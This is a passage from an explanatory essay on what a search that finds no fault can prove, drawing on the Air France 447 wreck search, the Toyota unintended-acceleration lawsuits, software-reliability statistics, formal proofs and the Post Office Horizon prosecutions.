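The search for a lost aircraft shows what happens when they are not. In June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic. Each of its two flight recorders carried a beacon that was supposed to emit sound under water. Ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. After further searches failed, French investigators asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the method, which applies the formula above to thousands of possible locations and lowers the probability of each according to how well ships had searched it.

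The analysts first estimated *d* for the listening ships. They assumed the ships had a 90 per cent chance of hearing a working beacon within range, and went no higher because estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. From earlier crashes, they put the chance that a beacon survived the impact at 80 per cent. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92 per cent chance of hearing at least one. If any crash that destroyed one beacon would also destroy the other, the chance was 72 per cent. The analysts thought the second case more realistic and settled on 77 per cent.

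A second beacon is useful only if it can survive when the first one fails. Sending more ships doesn't help if both beacons have failed, because there is no signal to detect. So if the beacons always survive or fail together, the probability of detection can't exceed 80 per cent, however many ships are sent.

Sonar found the wreck of Air France Flight 447 in April 2011, in an area where ships had already listened for its beacons. One recovered beacon produced no signal even with a fully charged battery, and the analysts concluded that both had probably failed. They had worried about this earlier and drawn a second map that assumed the beacons were dead, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of it. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area as cleared.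 Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, agrees that a single calculation covering both the wreck's location and the state of the beacons would have been better than two maps. Hearing no signal should have made the searchers less confident both that the wreck was in the area and that the beacons were working.

Different searches of software can also miss the same faults. NASA's engineers used several methods on the Camry's main processor, but they did not have the monitor chip's code, so none of these methods could find a mistake in it. The table below starts from a 10 per cent chance of a software cause and assumes that each search has a detection probability of 0.6. The last column also assumes that 30 per cent of the possible faults are invisible to every search.

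| Clean searches | Chance of a software cause if the searches are independent | If they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 3.2% |

After the second search, further searches of the same kind add almost no evidence. One search of a different kind, such as reading the monitor chip's code, could add more than the next eight.

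Too much agreement can even reduce confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a police line-up. A witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. But the police occasionally run the line-up badly, for example by surrounding the suspect with people who look nothing like the description, and then witnesses pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If this happens in one line-up in 10,000, ten witnesses who all pick the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three who all do. Witnesses make mistakes, so if many of them agree without exception, that suggests something is wrong with the line-up.

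The same reasoning applies to any tool that normally raises some false alarms. A static analysis tool nearly always flags something in a large code base, so if it flags nothing in 280,000 lines, somebody most likely set it up incorrectly. The sonar operators in the Atlantic had evidence that their equipment was working, because it detected objects as small as oil drums on the seabed. NASA's engineers had similar evidence, because their check against coding rules found thousands of violations. Those violations show that the check was running, but not that it could catch a rare timing bug.

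### When a search turns out to rest on a false premise

The dead beacons also show how far suspicion should rise when investigators learn that a search was flawed. Suppose an area of seabed had a 50 per cent chance of containing the wreck before the ships listened there. With a detection probability of 77 per cent, hearing nothing lowers this to 19 per cent. If the beacons then turn out never to have worked, *d* was zero and the probability returns to 50 per cent. The discovery only removes the evidence against the area, so it gives no reason to go above the original 50 per cent.

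NASA's negative finding became somewhat weaker evidence in this way after Barr testified about the missing memory protection and the code that the engineers had not seen. Someone who started with a 10 per cent probability of a fault and gave NASA's search a 0.6 chance of detecting it would have come down to about 4 per cent. If the testimony persuaded them that 0.3 was more realistic, they would go back up to about 7 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but with any numbers, learning that a search was worse than it seemed raises suspicion again and can't by itself raise it above where it stood before the search.

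The missing protection weakened the search, but it also made memory corruption more likely, which is a reason to raise *p*. If *p* rose from 10 to 15 per cent while *d* fell to 0.3, the result would be 11 per cent, slightly more than the starting figure. Barr's discoveries were therefore good reasons to reopen the question, but someone could accept all of them and still think software probably did not cause the crash.

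### Reasoning by elimination

In the Toyota dispute, one side was tempted to blame the software if inspectors found no mechanical fault, and the other to blame the driver if engineers found no software fault. Arguing by elimination is sound only with a complete list of possible causes and a fair starting probability for each.

This example uses invented starting probabilities for the cause of a crash: 80 per cent for pedal misapplication, 14 per cent for a mechanical fault, 1 per cent for software and 5 per cent for causes that nobody has thought of. The last two columns each add one more piece of evidence after inspectors have ruled out a mechanical fault.

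| Cause | At the start | No mechanical fault | Plus a clean software search (*d* = 0.6) | Plus strong evidence of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal misapplication | 80% | 93% | 94% | 12% |
| Mechanical fault | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Software | 1% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 15% |
| Not on the list | 5% | 6% | 6% | 74% |

Ruling out a mechanical fault raises the probability of each remaining cause in proportion, so software rises only from 1 per cent to 1.2, and most of the freed probability goes to the driver. The absence of a mechanical fault is therefore not enough to conclude that software was the cause. Blaming the driver because no software fault was found is plausible here, but the software search added only about one percentage point to the probability of that conclusion. The rest came from the initial 80 per cent and the mechanical inspection. If that 80 per cent was a prejudice against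 drivers, finding no software fault has not corrected it.

The last column resembles the plaintiffs' case in *Bookout*. It assumes evidence of braking that is 100 times less probable if the driver pressed the wrong pedal than if the driver did not. This evidence makes software a much more likely cause, but most of the probability goes to unlisted causes. If unlisted causes had started at 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, with the other weights unchanged, software would end at 53 per cent. So even someone convinced that Bookout was braking would have to decide how complete the list of causes was before blaming the software.

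The same problem arose in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (Toulson, 2013), an English appeal judgment about a fire at a recycling centre. The trial judge had narrowed the cause to either an electrician's discarded cigarette or an electrical arc from an old cable that someone had left live. He thought neither was likely in itself but the arc was much less likely, and held that the cigarette was therefore the probable cause. According to Mondaq's *Elementary my dear Watson causation and the burden of proof*, the appeal court let the result stand on the facts but rejected the rule that the less unlikely of two remaining causes is therefore the probable one.

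The trial judge's rule is arithmetically correct if the two causes are the only possible ones. If one is ten times as likely as the other, it has a 91 per cent chance of being right, even if both seemed far-fetched before the fire. But a judge who has worked through a list of causes may forget that it could be incomplete. Toulson discusses the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm seas after water burst into the engine room. The trial judge in that case rejected the insurers' theory of wear and tear and accepted that the ship had hit a submarine, although he thought this extremely improbable. The House of Lords overturned the decision. One of Lord Brandon's three reasons was that elimination works only when all the relevant facts are known, and the ship lay too deep for divers to examine the hole.

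Investigators can rule out one possible cause without identifying the actual one. In *Fosse Motor Engineers Ltd and others v Conde Nast*, a judge decided that agency workers had probably not started a fire with a cigarette, but could not choose between the two remaining causes. Such a finding is legitimate, but "probably not" can be a low standard. If exactly one of three equally likely causes was responsible, a court could truthfully say of each that it was probably not the cause.

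Fire investigators have gone further than the courts. In 2011 the US National Fire Protection Association's guide rejected "negative corpus", in which an investigator rules out every known ignition source and then names another for which there is no evidence. Cozen O'Connor's *Establishing the Cause of a Fire Through the Process of Elimination* (2013) quotes the guide's objection that this "generates un-testable hypotheses".

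The rule can exclude evidence even when suspicion is strong. *State of New Jersey v. Ronal Ordonez-Lima* (Ostrer, 2024) concerned a fatal house fire in which video showed the defendant alone on the porch shortly before flames appeared. The judge barred a detective from testifying that the fire was set deliberately, because the detective had relied on another investigator's unsupported view to rule out an electrical cause and on speculation to conclude that the fire was deliberate. The detective could still testify about where it had started.

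By this standard, investigators who find no mechanical fault can't blame software without positive evidence about the software. Barr's car tests supplied some, but no evidence that a task had stopped in Bookout's car. The 1989 study of undamaged brakes also had positive evidence, from its Audi experiment. But investigators who insist on direct evidence can never identify a cause that leaves no trace, even when it is the real one.

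### Comparing two rare causes

Once a crash has happened, the relative likelihood of its possible causes depends on how often each one produces a crash like it. People who doubt that software caused a crash often point out that dangerous malfunctions are extremely rare, but pedal misapplication is rare too.

In a rough comparison of figures from the Toyota dispute, pedal-error crashes and dangerous hardware faults look equally common. Koopman estimated that 430,000 Camrys would have 31 dangerous hardware faults a year. If there were about 250 million vehicles on US roads, the national estimate of 16,000 pedal-error crashes a year works out at around 28 for every 430,000 vehicles.

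The two figures are not comparable yet, because the first counts crashes and the second counts every dangerous fault in a chip. Most such faults might do something other than open the throttle, and the driver might stop the car even if one did. If one dangerous fault in 10 led to a crash of this type, there would be about nine pedal crashes for each crash caused by a chip fault, or about 90 if only one fault in 100 did. Software bugs, which Koopman's figure leaves out, would add an unknown number of crashes.

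Evidence about the particular crash can outweigh a ratio of 90 to one only if it is more than 90 times as probable if the electronics were to blame as if the driver was. A reliable record showing the driver's foot on the brake throughout might be that strong. The driver's statement that the car accelerated by itself is much weaker, because people who press the wrong pedal often say the same thing.

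The rates must also come from crashes similar to the one under investigation. The police figure includes any crash in which a driver admitted the mistake. It is a reasonable guide for a car that lurches forward in a car park, but a poor one for a long runaway on a motorway.

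## Can testing or mathematical proof show that a fault is absent?

Engineers can try to raise the probability of detecting a dangerous fault to nearly 100 per cent by running the software so many times that such a fault should have appeared, or by proving mathematically that the fault cannot exist.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails in a fraction *q* of trials, and the trials are independent of one another. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *q*, so it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find how large *q* could be before a clean run becomes surprising, set that probability to 5 per cent:

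(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, after *n* independent trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For example, 300 trials without a failure put the rate below 1 in 100. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that this particular machine is safe, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

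Drivers complained of unintended acceleration about once in every 1.4 billion miles. To show by testing that a car accelerates by itself less often than that, engineers would need three times as many miles, or 4.2 billion, without a single failure. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a thousand cars would have to drive day and night for 16 years. If one failure occurred, the multiple would rise from 3 to 4.7, and the requirement to 6.6 billion miles. Toyota's 35 million miles of tests, even without a failure, could only show that the rate was below one in 12 million miles, which is 120 times the rate of complaints.

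These miles also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. Independence between tests also matters, because a car that passes one lap of a test track on a dry day will probably pass the next. A thousand such laps therefore give engineers less evidence than a thousand varied journeys. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

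Someone also has to recognise a failure when it happens. If a self-driving car's safety monitor detects danger and brakes, and nobody is hurt, the monitor may have prevented a crash or braked unnecessarily. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a log that counts failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can make assessors dangerously overconfident in the software's reliability, even when they try to interpret the log cautiously.

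### Testing every case

Engineers need statistics because they cannot test everything the software might do. The Camry's main processor ran 24 tasks, and Barr told the jury that memory corruption could stop any number of them. Since each task is either running or stopped, there are 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million. Each task can also stop in thousands of different states, depending on factors such as whether cruise control is on or how far the driver is pressing the accelerator. Testing only 1,000 states per combination would require 16.8 billion tests. At one a minute, they would take 32,000 years and still not cover what the driver might do next.

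Barr called this test space "effectively infinite", which is a good reason not to test every case, but investigators can learn a lot from far fewer tests. There are only 24 ways to stop one task and 276 ways to stop two. Some results also cover many combinations. Stopping the fuel injection task stalled the engine, so the half of the 16.8 million combinations that include stopping that task are unlikely to produce a runaway car.

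The rule of three holds regardless of the number of possible cases. If engineers sample cases in proportion to how often they occur in real use, 3,000 trials without a failure put the failure rate below one in a thousand, whether there are a million possible cases or a trillion. Similarly, an opinion poll needs hardly any more respondents in a large country than in a small one. Sampling fails because the dangerous cases come up too rarely.

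### Failures too rare to measure

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long such testing would take for the most critical systems. Its example is a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

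Ultrareliability matters for cars too. Butler and Finelli apply the term to anything that fails less than once in 10 million hours. The failures that Toyota's critics suspected would have been rare enough to fall into this category, since one event per 1.4 billion miles is one in 47 million hours at 30 miles an hour.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding so much testing. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug appears less often than the one before.

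The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong. If each version fails once in a million inputs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers could measure these joint failures directly, but for a highly reliable system that would take as long as the testing they were trying to avoid.

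Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. In their model, if someone with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for *t* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is only 50 per cent, and the chance for another 9*t* hours is 10 per cent. Engineers can conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing only if they essentially believed it before they started.

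Testing is also worst at finding the faults that remain after earlier testing, because those that cause frequent failures get fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. No tester would expect to see such a fault. But 430,000 Camrys, each driven for an hour a day, together run for about 18,000 years every year, so the same fault would cause an error three or four times a year across the fleet.

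Some official guidance accepts these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, engineers can support that figure by testing the software on 30,000 demands without a failure, and a test of that size is often feasible.

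Investigators of a single crash may sometimes only need to show that software causes such crashes less often than a competing explanation does. The earlier estimate was 28 pedal-error crashes a year for every 430,000 vehicles. If each vehicle travels about 14,000 miles a year, showing that software causes crashes less often than pedal error would take about 650 million miles without a software failure. This is much less than 4.2 billion, but still 18 times as far as Toyota drove.

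### Adding evidence from before the test

Because feasible testing adds so little, the conclusion depends heavily on what engineers believed beforehand and whether they had good reasons for believing it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses such beliefs without claiming more than the evidence supports. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). An assessor states only the part of a belief that they can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below this level". The method then uses the complete set of starting probabilities that is least favourable to the software while still fitting that statement.

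Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe. Suppose its engineers are already 90 per cent confident that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. The calculation then goes as follows:

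1. The other 10 per cent has to go somewhere. The least favourable place is a fatality rate just above the human one. If the car were much more dangerous than that, it would probably kill someone during the test, so a clean test would quickly make that possibility unlikely.
2. A car that is just worse than a human driver has about a 47 per cent chance of completing 69 million miles without a fatality. A car that is 100 times safer will almost certainly complete them.
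3. A clean run of 69 million miles therefore roughly doubles the odds in the car's favour, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which is 95 per cent.

If the engineers start with only 10 per cent confidence, they need 476 million miles, which is more than the rule of three requires. In either case, they cannot use the result to claim that the car is more than 100 times safer than a human driver, because they had no evidence for that at the start.

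The reduction from 275 to 69 million miles is only as sound as the initial 90 per cent confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simulations, from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, or from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The monitor chip was the closest thing to such a subsystem in the Camry, but neither NASA nor Toyota had reviewed its code, so they had little basis for high confidence in it.

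A company's past successes give only limited confidence in its next project. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of *n* previous projects, someone with no prior opinion of the method should estimate the chance that the next one succeeds as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92 per cent, even if the new project closely resembles the old ones.

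More cautious assumptions can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025) give the example of an assessor who wants to be 99 per cent sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor commits only to a rough outline of that assumption and takes the worst case for the rest, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. Much of the smaller test's apparent strength came from unjustified details of the starting assumption.

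Changing conditions also reduce the value of old tests. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has handled 1,000 traffic scenarios in winter without a failure. Even if its assessors are 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, the winter record replaces only about 120 summer scenarios. A manufacturer that cites years of safe driving under other conditions may therefore have much less evidence than the mileage suggests.

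Evidence that software may contain no dangerous faults is especially useful for predicting whether it will keep running without failure. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) considers a safety system in a fleet of cars that has just run for a year without a failure. If there was a 50 per cent chance from the start that the system had no dangerous faults, the chance of another year without a failure is above 80 per cent, even in the worst case. For someone with no prior opinion, it would be 50 per cent. For predictions covering many years, however, the worst-case figure falls towards the original 50 per cent.

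Their analysis also shows that investigators can rule out a fault too easily if they assume that any fault would cause frequent failures. Under that assumption, even a short test with no failures almost rules out a fault, because a faulty program would have failed by then. The assumption sounds cautious, but the worst case is a fault that causes failures rarely enough to go unnoticed in the test and often enough to cause harm later.

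### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can rule out a fault, no matter how rarely the fault would take effect. But it proves a property of a model of the program, under stated assumptions about the hardware and surroundings.

Suppose two tasks each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. Each task reads the counter, adds 1 and writes the result back. If one task finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 2. But if both read 0 before either writes, both write 1 and the counter ends at 1. If either task can interrupt the other between steps, the six steps can occur in 20 orders, and 18 of them give the wrong answer. Yet interruptions at those moments may be so rare that testers never see one.

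A model checker, such as the one NASA's engineers used on the Camry software, finds an order of steps that occurs once in a billion runs as readily as one that occurs in every run. But two tasks of ten steps each already have 184,756 possible orders, and the number grows very quickly as steps are added, so engineers usually have to check a simplified model. If that model assumes that both tasks always keep running, the check cannot show what happens when one stops.

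Static analysis has to approximate what the code does. Some tools can guarantee that they miss no error of a certain kind, such as division by zero, but they also raise false alarms about correct code. Many others miss some errors to keep false alarms down, so a clean report from one of them doesn't prove that the code is free of the errors it looks for.

The best-known industrial-scale example of a full proof is seL4, a small operating system kernel. A kernel is the core program that decides which other programs run and what memory they may use. The developers wrote a computer-checked proof that seL4's C code matches a formal specification, and for some types of processor they extended the proof to the machine code that runs. They report on the project's website that the proofs rule out whole classes of error, including buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and memory leaks. A buffer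 overflow happens when a program writes past the end of its allotted space, and Barr listed it among the defects that could corrupt the Camry's memory.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what the developers did not prove. They take for granted about 340 lines of low-level code, some 1,200 lines that start the system up, and hardware that works correctly. They also assume that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. If a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, they write, the predictions of the proof "do not apply". Barr suggested a hardware disturbance of this kind as one way for Task X to stop. A proof of the Camry's operating system would not have excluded it, though error-correcting memory could have.

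A valid proof can also miss a danger because the specification is incomplete, as it was for an alarm clock whose designers forgot the change to summer time. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state exactly what they claim, because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. "Proved correct" is therefore too vague for a negative finding, so investigators should say which harmful behaviour the proof excludes.

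Despite these limits, a proof can help investigators a great deal. Instead of searching perhaps 280,000 lines of code for a fault that may not exist, they can check a short list of assumptions against the machine that did the damage, such as whether it was running the verified version and whether its memory was working. If every assumption held, the excluded fault did not cause the harm, but if any assumption failed, the proof no longer rules that fault out. For example, Toyota told NASA that the Camry's memory corrected errors. It did not, so even a flawless proof that relied on this claim would not have applied to the car.

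### Planting faults to test the investigators

Most software has no such proof, so investigators still need to know how good their search was. They can estimate the detection probability by fault seeding, in which someone secretly plants known faults in a copy of the software and counts how many the investigators find. Fault seeding tests the people and tools doing the search, unlike the fault injection in the Camry tests, in which engineers stopped tasks to see how the car would react.

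Suppose colleagues outside the team plant 20 faults in a copy of the throttle software, each capable of opening the throttle, and the investigators find 12. The estimated detection probability is 12/20, or 0.6. The earlier examples used the same figure, and a clean search lowered the chance of a software cause from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. But 20 faults is a small sample. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, finding 12 of them is compatible with a detection probability anywhere from 0.36 to 0.81, so the remaining chance of a software cause could be between 2 and 7 per cent. The same arithmetic limits what a series of clean replays of a learned model can show.

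The main objection is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Suppose that ten of the 20 were wrong constants and ten were timing errors, and that the investigators found all the constants but only two of the timing errors. Their overall score is still 0.6, but if the suspected cause is a timing error, the score that matters is 0.2. A search that finds nothing then lowers a 10 per cent suspicion only to about 8 per cent. Even planted timing errors may be too easy to find, because someone had to think of them, whereas the manufacturer's own reviews and tests have already missed the real faults in a finished product.

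Investigators can make the exercise more realistic by planting faults that engineers found in earlier versions of the same software, especially those that escaped detection for a long time. This requires a good record of past bugs, which Toyota did not have, according to Barr. Investigators can also have two teams search separately and compare the real faults they find. If one team finds eight faults and the other finds four of those eight, the second team's detection probability is about 0.5. This estimate is too high if both teams tend to find the same easy faults. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for NASA's team and Barr's because Barr's full report is not public.

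Both methods are better at showing that a search was weak than at showing that it was strong. If investigators miss most of the planted faults, they have little reason to think they would have found a subtler real one. Even if they find every planted fault, they may still miss the kind that nobody thought to plant.

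## Who has to prove that the software was or was not at fault?

An engineer who searches thoroughly and finds nothing can report that the cause is undetermined, but a court still has to decide for one side. The burden of proof determines which side must prove a point, and so which side loses if the evidence is too weak. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. In civil cases in common-law countries, the usual standard is "more likely than not", or a probability above 50 per cent. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must convince the jury beyond reasonable doubt.

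Jurors often cannot put an exact number on a probability, so the civil burden of proof can matter even when the probability is not exactly 50 per cent. Suppose the evidence lets them conclude only that the chance that software caused a crash is somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent. The driver then loses if the driver has to prove that software was the cause, but wins if the manufacturer has to prove that it was not. A verdict for the manufacturer may therefore mean only that the driver could not prove the claim, and is not always a finding that software did not cause the crash.

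### A claim without an identified bug

In October 2013, the same month as the *Bookout* verdict, a federal judge in California had to decide how much a driver must prove when the car keeps no record of its software's failures. In April 2009, Ida Starr St. John had stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school. She testified that the car "just went wild" when she took her foot off the brake, and that braking did not stop it. It hit a sign, a pine tree and a brick column at the school gymnasium. She died in 2012, and her estate pursued the lawsuit under Georgia law.

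Toyota asked for summary judgment, which ends a case before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. At this stage, a judge has to assume that the driver's testimony is true. The ruling therefore decides only whether a reasonable jury could blame the car.

Toyota argued that the estate could not name a precise fault or point to any trace of one. Judge James Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing*, let the design-defect claim proceed anyway. He reasoned as follows:

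1. Georgia law does not require a claimant to specify the exact defect. The claimant must show that the product did not operate as intended and that this caused the injury.
2. Georgia courts already allow circumstantial evidence of manufacturing defects when the direct evidence is gone. In one case, a tyre blowout had destroyed the part of the tyre that might have shown the flaw. The court thought it untenable to protect manufacturers whenever a defect destroys the evidence of itself.
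3. No published Georgia case had extended this to design defects. Selna predicted that the state's supreme court would do so here, because the Camry's software kept no record of its own failures and the driver could not "trace the untraceable".
4. The jury could deal with the main competing explanation. If jurors believed that St. John had not pressed the accelerator, the car must have malfunctioned.

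Selna wrote that the lack of any recorded failure would have supported Toyota if the software had tracked its failures. Because the software did not track them, the lack of evidence was "merely inconclusive". His reasoning agrees with the arithmetic for a search that finds no fault.

He also barred the estate's experts from testifying that software caused the crash, because he found that connection "too tenuous", but he let them describe faults that might have caused it. They could not testify that St. John was braking, because they had no personal knowledge of it. Selna suggested asking the jurors specifically whether she had pressed the accelerator, a question that was not on the *Bookout* verdict form.

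The case was due to be the first of the consolidated federal injury and death claims to go to trial (Insurance Journal, 2013). But Toyota began settling such claims after it lost *Bookout*, and no jury decided the case.

### The bug that nobody tested

In *Bookout*, Barr could not identify a bug that started the acceleration. In the St. John case, he and another expert, Carl Muckenhirn, said they had found a bug that could open the throttle from idle. The software checked whether the calculated throttle angle was within bounds. According to Barr, a mistake in this check could make the software ignore the calculated angle and use a stored value of 84 degrees, which is wide open. Muckenhirn said the trigger was a low voltage combined with a particular setting of the "limp home" indicator, but at his deposition he could not remember which setting.

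Selna excluded evidence of this "full-throttle bug" for two separate reasons, the first being that it came too late. According to the order in *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, initial expert reports were due on 12 April. Barr dated the discovery to about 14 May and delivered his report on it on 1 August, more than three weeks after the deadline for all expert evidence.

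The second reason was that nobody had tested the theory. Muckenhirn had agreed that engineers could trigger the bug and then check whether Toyota's fail-safes limited its effect. Selna accepted that the estate's experts could not test random, unrepeatable failures, but held that they had to test a theory if they could. He thought they had found the bug too late.

Oddly, these rulings together barred the estate's most specific theory because engineers could have tested it, but allowed a much vaguer one, that memory corruption has unpredictable effects and might open a throttle, because nobody could test it. Selna also barred Barr from discussing Task X specifically. If that task stops, the throttle stays where it is, and St. John's throttle had been at idle. Barr could still tell the jury that stopped tasks have unpredictable results.

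Each ruling is reasonable on its own. An engineer with the source code and a Camry could have confirmed the suspected bug or ruled it out. But a lawyer reading the rulings together might conclude that it is safer not to look for a specific bug, when an investigation should do exactly that. The fire investigators' objection to "un-testable hypotheses" also applies here, because no test can refute a theory that allows the software to do anything.

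### Objections to the ruling

Toyota's main legal objection was that Georgia courts do not infer a defect from a malfunction alone. In a 2007 case against Ford, the airbags failed to open in a vehicle that had been driven 50,000 miles in three years, and the claimants lost because they had not ruled out other causes. Selna replied that the parties in such cases disputed why a product had malfunctioned, whereas in this case they disputed whether the car had malfunctioned at all.

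This reply is incomplete because jurors who believed St. John would still have had to ask why a car about four years old had malfunctioned, and the answer could be wear or a bad repair. The estate's own experts suspected corrosion in the throttle. Code does not wear out, so a software bug that caused a malfunction in 2009 was probably in the car when Toyota sold it. But the jurors would first have had to decide that software was the cause.

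A claimant can win, however, without settling whether the software was at fault. In the earlier elimination example, strong evidence of braking left a 15 per cent probability that software was the cause and a 74 per cent probability that the cause was unlisted. An investigator could not conclude from those figures that the software was at fault. A court could still hold the manufacturer liable if other defects in the car made up most of the 74 per cent, because the claimant has to prove that the car was defective but not which part was.

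Other federal judges have been stricter. In a 2012 case about a fire in a parked Ford, a judge applying Georgia law ended the claim because the owner's expert would not say that a defect had probably caused the fire. Selna conceded that this decision would have decided the St. John case if it had been binding, but he thought it misread Georgia law.

A similar claim failed under Arizona law in the Ninth Circuit's *Jauregui v. PACCAR, Inc* (2026). Jose Luis Jauregui Soto died after his lorry collided with another that had stalled on a highway. His widow argued that the other lorry must have been defective because there was no other good explanation for the stall. The judges accepted that an unexplained failure may establish a defect in a new product, but the stalled lorry had already travelled about 121,000 miles without stalling. The widow also blamed the automatic braking system on her husband's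 lorry. Her expert, who had not read the system's code, concluded that its algorithm was faulty because the system had not activated. The trial judge excluded that opinion, and the appeal judges agreed.

The St. John evidence was better on both points because the driver had described the malfunction herself and the experts had read the code. The Arizona case shows that experts must still examine the available evidence even when a record is missing, though it is not a precedent and does not overrule Selna's reasoning.

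*Crashworthy Code* (Choi, 2019) suggests that, since perfect code is impossible, courts should instead ask whether the manufacturer built in adequate fault tolerance, meaning ways to limit the damage when code fails. This test would suit the Toyota evidence, which was much stronger on gaps in the fail-safes than on any bug that set off a crash. Claimants would still have to prove that better protection would have helped. A brake override, for example, helps only a driver who is pressing the brake. According to Toyota (2013), the jury in the Los Angeles case that the company won in October 2013 rejected a claim that a 2006 Camry was defective because it had no brake override.

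### The English presumption that the computer was working

Criminal courts in England and Wales assume that a computer worked properly unless someone produces evidence that it did not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as a rule of common law. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to prove that the computer was operating properly. According to Computer Weekly, the present rule followed a recommendation by the Law Commission, the body that advises on law reform.

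A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* notes that the burden then shifts back to the side relying on the software. The prosecution still has to prove guilt, but in practice the defendant must first find some sign of a fault, and the prosecution or its software supplier usually holds the records that would reveal one.

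### Post Office Horizon

The Post Office prosecutions show what can happen under this rule. Most British post offices are run by self-employed sub-postmasters, who used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon indicated a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated it as a real loss. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself and maintained that Horizon was robust. It had concluded that the software was not at fault without doing the investigation needed to support that conclusion.

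Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes the double edged sword of justice* (2025). The previous 11 years had seen 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon's introduction in 1996. The rate rose from about eight a year to more than 50. Such a jump should have raised suspicion about the software, although a better accounting system might also catch more thieves. Each court, however, saw only the shortfall of the person it was trying.

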